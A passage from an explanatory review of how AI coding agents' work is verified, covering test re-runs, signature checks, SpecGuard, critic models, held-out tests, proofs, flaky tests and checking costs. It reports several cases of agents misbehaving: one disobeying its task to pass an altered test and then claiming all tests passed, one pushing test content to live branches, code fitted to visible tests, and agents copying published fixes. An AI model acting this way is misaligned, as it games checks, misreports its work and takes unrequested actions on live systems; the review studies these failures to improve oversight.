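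Le and colleagues run the tests on a known correct solution before they add a bug to their collection. This shows that at least one program can pass, but not that the tests accept other correct programs. To check that, the task-setter needs a second solution by someone who has seen only the task. A contract also helps, because it can state in advance the names of any functions the tests call, so the agent doesn't have to guess them.

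The contract can cause false rejects of its own, of course, as with the re-exported `order_total`.

Right code can also fail because of how the verifier handles the test files. In one case that Le and colleagues describe, an agent correctly fixed Fiber, a web framework, and then improved a test in a file that the developers' own fix had also changed. The grader couldn't apply the developers' changes on top of the agent's, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Replacing the whole test file with a trusted copy avoids them, but right code can still fail because of flaky tests.

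### Finding a contradiction before the agent starts

Sometimes no correct program can pass, because a test contradicts the task. Suppose the shop's task says to round once, but a test requires 0.90 for the three items at 0.33. An agent can then pass only by disobeying the task. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) altered a test, and an agent then removed a protection for users' login sessions that the task had told it to keep, and reported that all tests passed.

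SpecGuard looks for such contradictions before any coding agent starts work. One model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes down the intended behaviour in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Another model translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, so that the inputs from each test go into the specification. If an answer differs from what the test requires, Lean can check a proof of this statement:

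`¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)`

In words, no function `f` satisfies both the specification and the tests. For the shop, the specification would give 0.89 and the test would require 0.90, so the proof is simple arithmetic. Translating the English and the Python faithfully is the difficult part. Biyani and Dvijotham hide the tests from the first model so that it can't copy a test's mistake into the specification.

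They tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks after altering the tests to contradict the descriptions. For comparison, they gave the same model the code and tests and asked it directly whether there was a conflict, taking the majority of five answers. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Verdict | SpecGuard | Asking the model directly |
|---|---|---|
| Altered task: conflict found | 57.0% | 60.2% |
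| Altered task: wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Altered task: inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| Unaltered task: false alarm | 6.0% | 2.3% |

With this model, SpecGuard did not find more conflicts than asking the model directly, but it abstained on most of the conflicts it could not establish, while the model cleared them when asked directly. SpecGuard also produced a proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks, which anyone can recheck without trusting the model. With Claude Fable 5, it found more conflicts (72.8%).

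As with a signature checker's abstentions, the task-setter has to decide whether these should block the work. If only tasks with a reported conflict are held back, SpecGuard stops 57% of the altered tasks and 6% of the sound ones. If inconclusive tasks are held back as well, it stops about 92% of the altered tasks and 24% of the sound ones. The stricter rule seems worthwhile if a person can look at a task in a few minutes, and much less so if each delay holds up a team.

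A proof is reliable only if the translation it is based on is accurate. The researchers examined 60 translations that had led to proofs and found 52 faithful, two weak and six wrong. They also ran SpecGuard on 22 genuine conflicts from recent GitHub projects. It found nine, wrongly cleared one and abstained on twelve. SpecGuard detects only contradictions, so it would not reveal that the shop's tests lack a three-item case, because the twelve single-item tests are consistent with the task.

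### Which check catches which failure

In the table, re-running means the full procedure in a clean container with the tests already on the list, and comparing signatures means requiring an exact match with the contract. A parser can look for more than signatures, as Chacón Sartori's detector did when it flagged 62.9% of the failed combinations. But a one-line contract gives a parser only the signature to compare. When both checks miss wrong code, the remaining options are better tests or a reviewer that chooses its own inputs.

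| Failure | Example | Re-running the tests | Comparing signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong code** | | | |
| Fault in tested behaviour | An empty order causes an error | Catches it | Misses it |
| A listed test is missing | The agent never saved `test_rounds_once` | Catches it by comparing names | Misses it |
| A decorator changes how to call the function | `@audited` requires a `user` argument | Catches it | Misses it |
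| Wrong interface in a call that no test makes | `rate` instead of `discount`, with full-price tests only | Misses it | Catches it |
| Interface looser than agreed | The asterisk is missing | Misses it | Catches it |
| Fault in untested behaviour | The function rounds each item, with single-item tests only | Misses it | Misses it |
| Tests share the agent's misreading | The agent's own test requires 0.90 | Misses it, unless someone else supplies the answers | Misses it |
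| Code fitted to visible tests | The "compiler" that memorised answers | Misses it, unless some tests are held out | Misses it |
| Working code of poor quality | A long-winded patch that ignores conventions | Misses it | Misses it |
| **Right code** | | | |
| A test contradicts the task or adds to it | The test requires two spaces and the task one | Wrongly rejects the code | Accepts the code |
| The contract or checker is too narrow | The package re-exports `order_total` from another file | Accepts the code | Wrongly rejects the code |
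| **Code of unknown origin** | | | |
| A copied answer | The agent finds the published fix | Cannot tell; the log may show it | Cannot tell; the log may show it |

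## The case for an independent reviewer that devises its own checks

If all twelve tests use a single item, neither fixed check catches the version of `order_total` that rounds each item. But a reviewer who reads the task may well wonder what happens with several items, and one call would then expose the fault.

People who favour an independent reviewer argue that no fixed list of tests can replace one, because a list covers only the cases its authors thought of. Sion and April add that missing tests matter even when the code is correct, because if an agent handles a difficult case but never tests it, a later change can break it without any test failing. On this view, someone other than the code's author has to read the task, choose new inputs and work out the right answers.

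### More checking by the agent itself

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares independent review with the simpler option of having the agent check its own work more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 verification designs with seven coding models on about thirty tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Without any of these designs, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

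The table shows how many percentage points each kind of design added, and the cost with the design as a multiple of the cost without it. The cost includes any review and the repairs that follow. A completion gate is a message the harness sends when the agent tries to finish, to make the agent look at its work again.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
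| Instructions at the start (2 designs) | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gates that reject the work (3) | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| A gate that asks for an early recheck (1) | +4.8 | 1.13 | +4.1 | 1.20 |
| A separate critic (4) | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

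The other four gates added at most 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.5 on SWE-bench.

The rejecting gates send every agent a message that an automated check found the task incomplete, although no such check was run. On Terminal-Bench, the agents then typically took another 12 to 19 steps, which helps explain the cost. The best of these gates gained almost as much on SWE-bench as the best critic, so the critic's main advantage there is its lower cost.

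Reminding agents to check their work more often isn't enough, because they can still choose the wrong checks. Without reminders, the agents checked their edits after only 6.2–13.6% of editing turns, depending on the model. When the harness sent a reminder after each edit, worded as a message from the user, they ran a check within two turns after 58–72% of the reminders. Yet scores rose by an average of only 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and fell slightly on SWE-bench. After one reminder, for example, DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a rewritten database query returned the same results but did not check whether it met the task's limit on running time.

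Self-checking can do damage. Kimi K2.7 Code responded to a gate by testing a website's deployment. It pushed test content to the live branches and left it there, and the run failed. The same model had passed without the gate.

### What a separate critic does

One inexpensive model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the work of all seven coding models. It received the task, the agent's changes and access to the agent's sandbox. Its instructions were to list the requirements first, including where a solution that looks right could still be wrong. It then had to run the program for each requirement and compute the expected answer from the task, without copying the agent's method. It could approve only what its own tests had demonstrated. If it objected, the harness passed its findings to the agent and accepted the next version without another review.

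In one task, the agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. Its pattern worked when the date came after the address. The critic tried a line with the date first and found no match, and the agent repaired the pattern. In another task, an agent had translated a COBOL program into Python and compared the two on valid and invalid transactions. The critic tried a purchase that cost more than the buyer had. The Python version wrote a minus sign that COBOL's unsigned field leaves out, which made the record one character too long. The model failed both tasks when it worked without a critic.

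These gains measure what the agent delivered after its repairs. They don't show how often the critic approved wrong work or objected to correct work. Those error rates matter more if the critic's verdict decides whether to accept the code.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how the critic chose its checks. Some critics built their list from the task alone. Others also treated the agent's assumptions and claims as hypotheses to disprove. The gains in percentage points were:

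| What the critic received besides the task | Benchmark | Guided by the task alone | Also guided by the agent's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes | Terminal-Bench | +6.9 | +5.9 |
| The changes | SWE-bench Verified | +6.6 | +5.1 |
| The changes and the trajectory | Terminal-Bench | +9.5 | +8.4 |
| The changes and the trajectory | SWE-bench Verified | +3.9 | +6.1 |

The critic guided by the task alone did better in three of the four averages and worse in one, which suggests that the agent's account can either mislead a reviewer or show it where to look. But the evidence is limited. In the first row, the researchers measured the two critics against different baselines, and final accuracy was slightly higher with the claim-guided critic (62.7% against 62.0%). The comparison also doesn't show how a critic performs without seeing the agent's account, because both critics in the last two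 rows could read the whole trajectory. Providing the trajectory raised the critic's cost by 29–43% without a consistent benefit, so the researchers recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes.

In all four designs, the critic worked in the agent's own sandbox, though it was told not to change the delivered files. Having it work on a copy in a fresh container would be safer, as it is for re-running tests.

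### Separating the builder from the assurance

Sion and April want a stricter separation. In their framework, a *build plane* produces the program and an *assurance plane* produces the evidence about it. Before any code exists, a person approves a contract that lists what the evidence must show. For the shop, the contract could require evidence that the function rounds the discounted total exactly once. If the task doesn't specify whether a discount may exceed 1, the contract lists this as an open question.

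The verifier then works in two phases. In the first phase, it sees the specification, the contract and the function signatures, but not the code. It writes its tests, which the framework freezes so that the code can't influence them. In the second phase, it may read the code and add tests. For example, it makes small changes to the program and writes a new test for each change that the existing tests fail to detect.

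When a test fails, the builder receives a counterexample with the input, the result and the guarantee that the program violated. For the faulty `order_total`, the input would be three items at 0.33 and a discount of 0.10, and the result would be 0.90. The builder never sees the test code, so the tests stay held out. The verifier doesn't suggest a fix, because it would then become a second builder with an interest in its own solution. At the end, a person reads a report of what the verifier confirmed, what it found to be wrong and what it could not check, and decides whether to release the program.

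Sion and April tested part of this on three small Python services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The same model then acted as verifier in a fresh context. The verifier worked directly from the specification, so the study doesn't show whether approving a contract in advance helps.

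All 15 programs were correct. To compare the tests, the researchers therefore used 46 faults that they and two other models had planted in reference versions of the services:

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context, first phase only | 90.6% |
| The same model in a fresh context, second phase only | 93.7% |
| The same model in a fresh context, both phases | 95.4% |
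| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% |

The fresh verifier did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on 34. The improvement came from two of the services. On the third, both found the same 14 of 15 faults every time. Where the verifier did better, the builder had typically implemented a subtle rule correctly without testing it. For instance, the payment service uses keys to recognise repeated requests, and the builder correctly tied each key to a user rather than a login session but had no test for this.

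However, if the verifier's tests had decided whether to release the code, they would have blocked the correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Much of this was due to a bug in the researchers' harness, which called every test without arguments, so any test that needed them failed. After the researchers fixed this, the tests still blocked the correct program in 8 of the 15 runs, although only 0.7% of the tests were wrong. Small error rates add up across a suite. If 100 tests each have an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%.

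The builder can help find such errors. In one run, it left its program unchanged and replied that the verifier had called its own tests without arguments. If the harness reports this reply instead of just blocking the code, a person can settle the dispute quickly.

### Turning a reviewer's judgement into tests

A reviewer can also write its tests before there is a solution to review. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to write tests for a reported bug and another to fix the bug. The test agent sees only the bug report and the original code. It submits a test, the command that runs it and a description of the behaviour it checks. The harness runs the test on the original code and accepts it only if it fails cleanly there. It then freezes the test, so the repair agent can revise only the program. If the test agent has no test accepted in five attempts, the harness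 leaves the repair agent's first patch unchanged.

In one case from Django, a web framework, a function had to reject an argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so an empty list got through. The generated test tried an empty list, and the second patch fixed the condition.

Whether this helps depends on who writes the tests. The researchers kept one repair agent, based on the small model Qwen3.5-35B, and changed only the source of the tests:

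| Source of the tests | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% |
| The same small model | 57.3% |
| The small model after training in test-writing | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's own hidden tests | 69.4% |

The untrained model's tests made the results worse. Only 22.2% of them failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, compared with 87.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A test can fail on the old code because it checks for something that isn't in the bug report, and the repair agent may then damage a good patch while trying to make the test pass.

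*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks other than bug fixes. A coding agent writes a complete verifier without seeing a solution. It works from the task, the starting environment and an exact description of the evidence the verifier will receive, such as a database before and after the work. If the changes in the database contradict the trajectory, the verifier relies on the database, as in the earlier flight-booking example.

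On the coding and terminal tasks, the harness then runs the new verifier on a solution known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, which is often the only wrong answer available before anyone has attempted the task. A harness should discard a verifier that accepts the starting state, because it would also accept an agent that did nothing. Tests that protect existing behaviour should pass on the starting state, but then something else has to check the requested change. Veritas tries once to replace a verifier that fails this check and, if the replacement also has problems, delivers the original. That may be acceptable in an experiment, but a harness that decides whether to accept code should report that it has no verdict.

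Even official benchmarks can fail this test. τ²-bench tests customer-service agents, and on 23 of its 146 airline and banking tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33, the official verifier rejected inaction but accepted at least one near miss, such as a run with one step left out. Near misses are also a better way to test a verifier for new code such as `order_total`, where a failure beforehand proves little. The task-setter could try the verifier on a near miss such as the version that rounds each item.

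To measure the quality of the verifiers, Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared their verdicts with official ones that they had checked. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A missing verdict counted as wrong. When all the systems used the same model, Veritas scored 0.720 on SWE-bench Verified, while seven ordinary coding agents scored between 0.396 and 0.693. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas scored 0.465 and the best of the others scored 0.387. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, though, OpenAI's own Codex did slightly better than Veritas on both benchmarks.

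The generated verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Adding more checks can make this worse. The researchers tried removing the rules that, among other things, tell the agent to keep each check as loose as possible. The agent then wrote more checks, and the score on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250.

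### When the check is a proof

A machine-checked proof is the extreme case of a repeatable check. It covers every input that meets a stated condition, and anyone can use a program to verify it again without trusting whoever wrote it, though someone still has to state the right property to prove.

In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) prepared 24 packages that each contained a program, a specification and a proof. Every proof passed, although 12 packages had a planted defect. In one, an added rule skipped the faulty part of the program and asserted the desired result. A model that audited the packages found all 12 defects and accepted the 12 sound packages, but the sample is small.

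Agents also make such mistakes on their own. Some proved a claim about a loop only for inputs of zero or less, where the loop never runs. Similarly, an agent could validly prove that `order_total` returns the sum of the individually rounded prices, and the shop would still charge 0.90.

The formal description of the programming language can be wrong too. An early version of the researchers' rules for Python gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, while Python gives −2.

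### Whether reviewers repeat the author's mistakes

If two reviewers each miss a fifth of all faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only one fault in 25 gets past both. If they miss the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family miss nearly the same faults because they share their architecture and training data. It also argues that without an outside specification, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself.

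There is some evidence that models make similar mistakes. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that errors in model-written programs cluster tightly, while human errors vary much more. But models that make similar errors when writing code won't necessarily overlook them when reviewing it.

In these experiments, a reviewer could be useful even when it shared the builder's model. Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7% when it used tests it had written in a separate context. In Sion and April's study, the builder's model, run in a fresh context, found more faults than the builder's own tests, while GPT-5.5, from another provider, found no more than the builder. But GPT-5.5 used little more than half as many tokens as the Claude verifier, and may have been less thorough or less capable. *When Does a Second Model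 Help?* (2026), which compares self-review with reviews by other models, also acknowledges that it is hard to separate a reviewer's independence from its ability.

An independent reviewer may still misread the specification in the same way as the builder. Sion and April couldn't observe whether a fresh copy of the model would repeat a misreading, because their builder never misread the specification. Tao and colleagues say that their two agents can still share a wrong interpretation. A different model may help, but a clear specification and expected answers from the task-setter would address the problem more directly.

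Model reviewers also vary from one run to the next. Zhang, Bai and colleagues repeatedly gave the same input to the model that judges another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks. The tests that a reviewer invents also vary. Two of the planted faults in the document and payment service tied information to a session instead of a user. Over five runs, the fresh verifier had ten chances to catch these faults and caught six.

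A second round of review doesn't reliably fix this. In the harness study, it raised the average on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.6%, but Kimi K2.7 Code's score fell from 60.7% to 58.3%. Longer, more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code even more, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).

It therefore makes sense to use the reviewer to find counterexamples and keep the good ones as tests. If it reports that the code totals three items at 0.33 as 0.90, the task-setter can work out the right answer by hand and add the case to the tests. Every later re-run will catch the fault, even if the next reviewer doesn't check for it. An objection without a failing input is better treated as a question for the task-setter than as grounds for rejecting the code.

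## What the checks cost in time and computing

Every counterexample the task-setter keeps as a test makes all later re-runs a little longer. One more test for `order_total` hardly matters in a single run, but a company whose agents submit hundreds of changes a day runs its whole test suite hundreds of times a day.

For each submission, the verifier has to prepare an environment and run the tests, perhaps more than once. It also has to store the environment for the next submission. The cost is therefore roughly:

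cost per submission = price per minute × (set-up time + number of runs × test time) + share of storage

The total time and computing needed is the amount for one submission times the number of submissions. If an agent repairs its code and resubmits it, that counts as a second submission.

### Set-up and test time

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MiniSandbox*, timed both parts while training small models to repair code. They compared ordinary containers with a lighter method, which keeps only the project and its Python packages in compressed archives and unpacks them into a private folder for each task. The average times per task were:

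| | Containers | Unpacked archives |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | 89–91 seconds | 23–24 seconds |
| Running the tests and scoring the result | 15–16 seconds | 10–11 seconds |

With containers, set-up took about 85% of the combined time. The researchers ran 128 tasks at once, so verification might be faster on a less busy machine.

Some projects need far longer. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), a benchmark in which agents build test environments, sets upper limits of 30 minutes for building an environment and 45 minutes for running its tests.

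Short runs are cheap. Buildkite, a competitor of GitHub, lists GitHub's price for a Linux machine as $0.006 per minute. At that rate, 106 seconds of set-up and testing cost about one cent, and a submission that used the full 75 minutes Multi-Docker-Eval allows would cost 45 cents.

*The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a system of agents that maintains two pieces of production software. Running automated builds and tests on GitHub's machines costs about $50–100 a month, a sixth to a quarter of the system's total bill. The total comes to about 38 cents per merged pull request, so building and testing account for perhaps 6 to 9 cents. These are the project's own figures.

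Parsing avoids nearly all of the set-up because, as *SWE-World* (2026) explains, reading a repository requires only access to its files. Biome took 144 milliseconds for 236 files, according to a log line quoted by Yang and colleagues. Biome doesn't parse Python, and one log line is not a benchmark, but a signature check very likely takes much less time than a minute and a half of set-up.

An AI reviewer costs more than re-running tests or parsing files because it needs a model as well as a machine. Since June 2026, GitHub has charged separately for the model and the machine when Copilot reviews code in a private repository (GitHub, 2026).

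### Storage

A container starts from an image, which is a stored copy of the files it needs. Published sizes for the 500 images of SWE-bench Verified differ widely:

| What was stored | Size |
|---|---|
| One image per task, as counted by Yuan and colleagues | 605 GB |
| The original images, as counted by LogicStar | 240 GiB |
| The original images, as counted by Epoch AI | 189 GiB |
| The archives of Yuan and colleagues | 89 GB |
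| LogicStar's reorganised images | 31 GiB |
| Epoch AI's reorganised images | 30 GiB |
| LogicStar's images in a single compressed file | 5 GiB |

Part of the difference probably comes from double counting. Docker, the most common program for containers, builds an image from layers, and images that share a layer need only one copy of it. For the full SWE-bench, Epoch AI got 3,129 GiB by adding up the sizes of the images, but 684 GiB by counting each layer once.

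Both reorganisations reduce duplication. In the original images, each task has its own copy of the project's history. Epoch AI moved that history into a layer that many tasks share, which cut the last layer of one Django image from 330 MB to 40 MB. LogicStar's *How We Made SWE-Bench 50x Smaller* (2025) describes images that each store only the changes since the previous one. LogicStar warns against the simpler approach of starting every task from the latest version of the project and going back to an older one. The later history stays in the image, and agents have used it to find the published fix.

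According to LogicStar, downloading the original images takes between half an hour and several hours with a paid account. Without an account, it takes 30 hours because downloads are limited to 100 images every six hours.

A company that checks many changes to one program needs far fewer images than a benchmark does, because it can reuse the same image until the program's dependencies change. A benchmark needs hundreds because each task starts from a different version of a project, though Epoch AI notes that 850 Django tasks use only 12 sets of dependencies.

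### More submissions

The number of submissions is growing quickly. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for continuous integration (CI), the practice of automatically building and testing every change. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari) reports that the service ran 3.26 billion times in September 2026, more than four times as often as a year earlier. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying that it used 500 million minutes of machine time a week in 2023, 1 billion a week in 2025, and 2.1 billion partway through one week in April 2026.

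Agents probably explain much of this. *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September, up from 17% in March. But GitHub Actions isn't only used for testing, so the figures don't show how much computing went into checking agents' code.

### Flaky tests and repeated runs

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Its result may depend on a random number, a slow network or the order in which two processes finish.

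Even rare failures add up in a large suite. Suppose the shop has 500 tests, and each fails 0.05% of the time for reasons that have nothing to do with the code. If the failures are independent, the chance that correct code passes all of them is:

0.9995^500 ≈ 0.779

The verifier would reject about 22% of correct submissions. With 2,000 such tests, it would reject 63%.

A common remedy for spurious test failures is to give each test up to three attempts and accept one pass. The verifier then rejects a correct submission only if a test fails spuriously three times in a row, which happens to about one correct submission in 16 million.

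However, some faults in the code also appear only some of the time. Suppose the agent's checkout page keeps the running total in a variable that all customers share. A test that places two orders at once might fail half the time, depending on which order finishes first. If the test gets three attempts and needs to pass only once, its chance of passing rises from 50% to 87.5% (1 − 0.5³).

Other rules strike a different balance. The last column considers only the test that exposes the fault:

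| Rule | Correct submissions rejected | Chance that the faulty code passes its test |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22% | 50% |
| Three attempts, one pass is enough | About 1 in 16 million | 87.5% |
| After a failure, the test must pass ten times in a row | 0.12% | 50.05% |
| The whole suite must pass three times | 53% | 12.5% |

The third rule seems clearly better than the second. It removes nearly all the false rejections and barely raises the chance that faulty code passes. It also takes little computing time, because the verifier repeats only the tests that failed. To catch more intermittent faults, the task-setter can require the few tests that cover the changed code to pass several times in a row. A test that fails half the time passes ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time.

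All of this assumes that failures are independent. If a test needs an outside service that is down for an hour, every retry during that hour will fail. Retries also can't help if the first attempt left behind a file that breaks the second, unless the verifier starts each retry from a fresh copy.

Measured failures are rarer than in the example, and they are concentrated in a few projects. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) covers 2,162 saved versions of software, and the researchers apparently ran each version's test suite 30 times. Seven versions (0.32%) were flaky, all from two projects. Three of them caused 17 failures across all 64,860 runs, or 0.03%. Another version's suite failed in 5 of its 30 runs, so a single run would reject that version about one time in six. A company should therefore measure how often its own tests are flaky before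 choosing a rule.

Agents may write flaky tests more often than people do. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), a static analysis flagged agents' tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones, mainly because more of them used random values or wrote to the disk. The analysis didn't confirm that the flagged tests were flaky, and *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often doesn't contain the information needed to tell.

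Running the tests repeatedly is more reliable than running them once, but rare failures take many runs to find. *Multi-Docker-Eval* runs its tests three times. *FlakyGuard* (2025), a study at Uber, ran each test 1,000 times to capture a failure. Even 1,000 runs would have only about a 39% chance of catching a test that fails 0.05% of the time.

### When a check pays for itself

A check saves money when it stops wrong code that would otherwise have got through. Let *q* be the share of all submissions that the check correctly stops, *L* the cost of missing one of them, and *C* the cost of checking one submission. Over *N* submissions, the check saves *N* × *q* × *L* and costs *N* × *C*. The number of submissions cancels out, so the check pays when:

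q × L > C

*L* is the extra cost of finding the fault later. It includes wrong bills and the time that customers and developers lose, but not the repair, which somebody has to make either way. The time that Yang and colleagues recorded after disputed claims would be a poor estimate of *L* because it includes repairs.

Suppose a missed fault costs the shop $100. If a re-run costs one cent, it saves money if it correctly stops more than one submission in 10,000. At 45 cents per re-run, the threshold is about one in 220.

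*C* must also include the cost of false rejections, which can far exceed the machine cost. If each false rejection takes $10 worth of a developer's time and the verifier rejects 22% of correct submissions, false rejections add about $2.20 per submission. The re-run then has to stop at least one wrong submission in 45 to pay for itself. Under the rule that requires ten passes after a failure, false rejections cost only about 1.2 cents per submission, and the threshold falls to roughly one in 4,500.

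If the shop already runs one check, *q* for a second check counts only the faults the first one misses. A reviewer that reports only the failing tests that the re-run also finds saves nothing, however many it reports.

The 37% of reports with an unfaithful claim is not an estimate of *q*, because Yang and colleagues counted unfaithful reports, not wrong code, and either can occur without the other. *q* also excludes wrong code that the check can't detect, such as the faulty rounding when all tests use a single item.

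Suppose that 370 of 1,000 submissions have unfaithful reports, that 80 contain wrong code, and that a re-run exposes 30 of those 80. Then *q* is 3%, and would be even if every report were faithful. The re-run prevents losses of $3 per submission, but using 37% for *q* would give $37. For harder tasks, *q* could also be higher than 37%, given the low scores in AgentSWE.

### Ways to spend less

The verifier can parse the files and compare signatures before it prepares a container, then run only the code that passes. Checking signatures first doesn't cause any more correct code to be rejected than checking them later would. If the parser rejected 16% of submissions, as AECP's checker did, the verifier would avoid about one run in six. However, an agent that submits a wrong signature doesn't find out about its failing tests until the next round.

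Reusing environments can save time. *daVinci-Env* (2026) keeps each container image until its build instructions change, which made validation five times as fast when only the test script had changed. *SWE-Opt* (2026) identifies its stored images by a hash, so every run starts from the same image. A rebuilt image may differ from the original unless the build instructions fix every package's version. But code that passes in a stored image may fail for a customer who installs newer packages. The verifier also must build the image before the agent starts work and discard every container after use, or a fabricated dependency could survive into the next run.

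Lighter environments don't suit every project. Yuan and colleagues kept only about 20,000 of 50,000 training tasks, because the others needed more than the default installation commands. They recommend containers for tasks that depend on particular system software.

The verifier can also run more submissions at once on each machine, but SWE-bench's *Docker Setup Guide* warns that too many parallel workers slow the whole run down, and recommends about 12 on a machine with 16 cores. An overloaded machine may also add flaky failures by making correct code exceed a time limit. To reduce this risk, *daVinci-Env* reserves four cores for each container and caps its memory at 24 GB.

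**The verifier can run only the tests affected by a change.** When it runs the tests on the old code, it can record which source files each test uses. If the agent changes the file that contains `order_total`, the verifier runs only the tests that used that file. If this selects 50 of 500 tests, it also reduces the false rejection rate in the earlier example from 22% to 2.5%.

But the record can miss connections. If the agent edits a price list that the program reads from disk, a record of only source files won't show which tests depend on it. The verifier should run every test after a change to a package version or the test configuration. Skipping tests may also save less time than expected. In the container runs that Yuan and colleagues timed, the tests took only about 15% of the time, so skipping them all would have saved no more than that.

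A company can run the affected tests immediately after each change and the full suite every night. If the nightly run fails after 64 changes, somebody can find the one responsible by testing the version halfway through, then doing the same with whichever half contains the fault. That takes six runs, provided the failing test isn't flaky, and the faulty code is in use in the meantime.

Checking one submission in ten cuts the time and computing needed by 90%, but it also lets through 90% of the faults that the check would have stopped. Both sides of the break-even rule shrink by the same factor, so if a check is worth running on a randomly chosen submission, it is worth running on all of them, unless the company has too few machines to do so.

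Choosing submissions by risk makes more sense, because *L* varies. A fault in `order_total` affects every customer's bill, while a fault in an internal report may waste a few minutes. LogicStar similarly proposes stricter checks for changes that could do more damage.

The shop can still estimate *q* by running an expensive check on a few hundred random submissions and having someone confirm which rejections were right. If the check correctly stops none of 300, *q* is probably below 1%, since at 1% the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At $100 per missed fault, that would rule out a check that costs more than a dollar per submission, but not a re-run that costs one cent.
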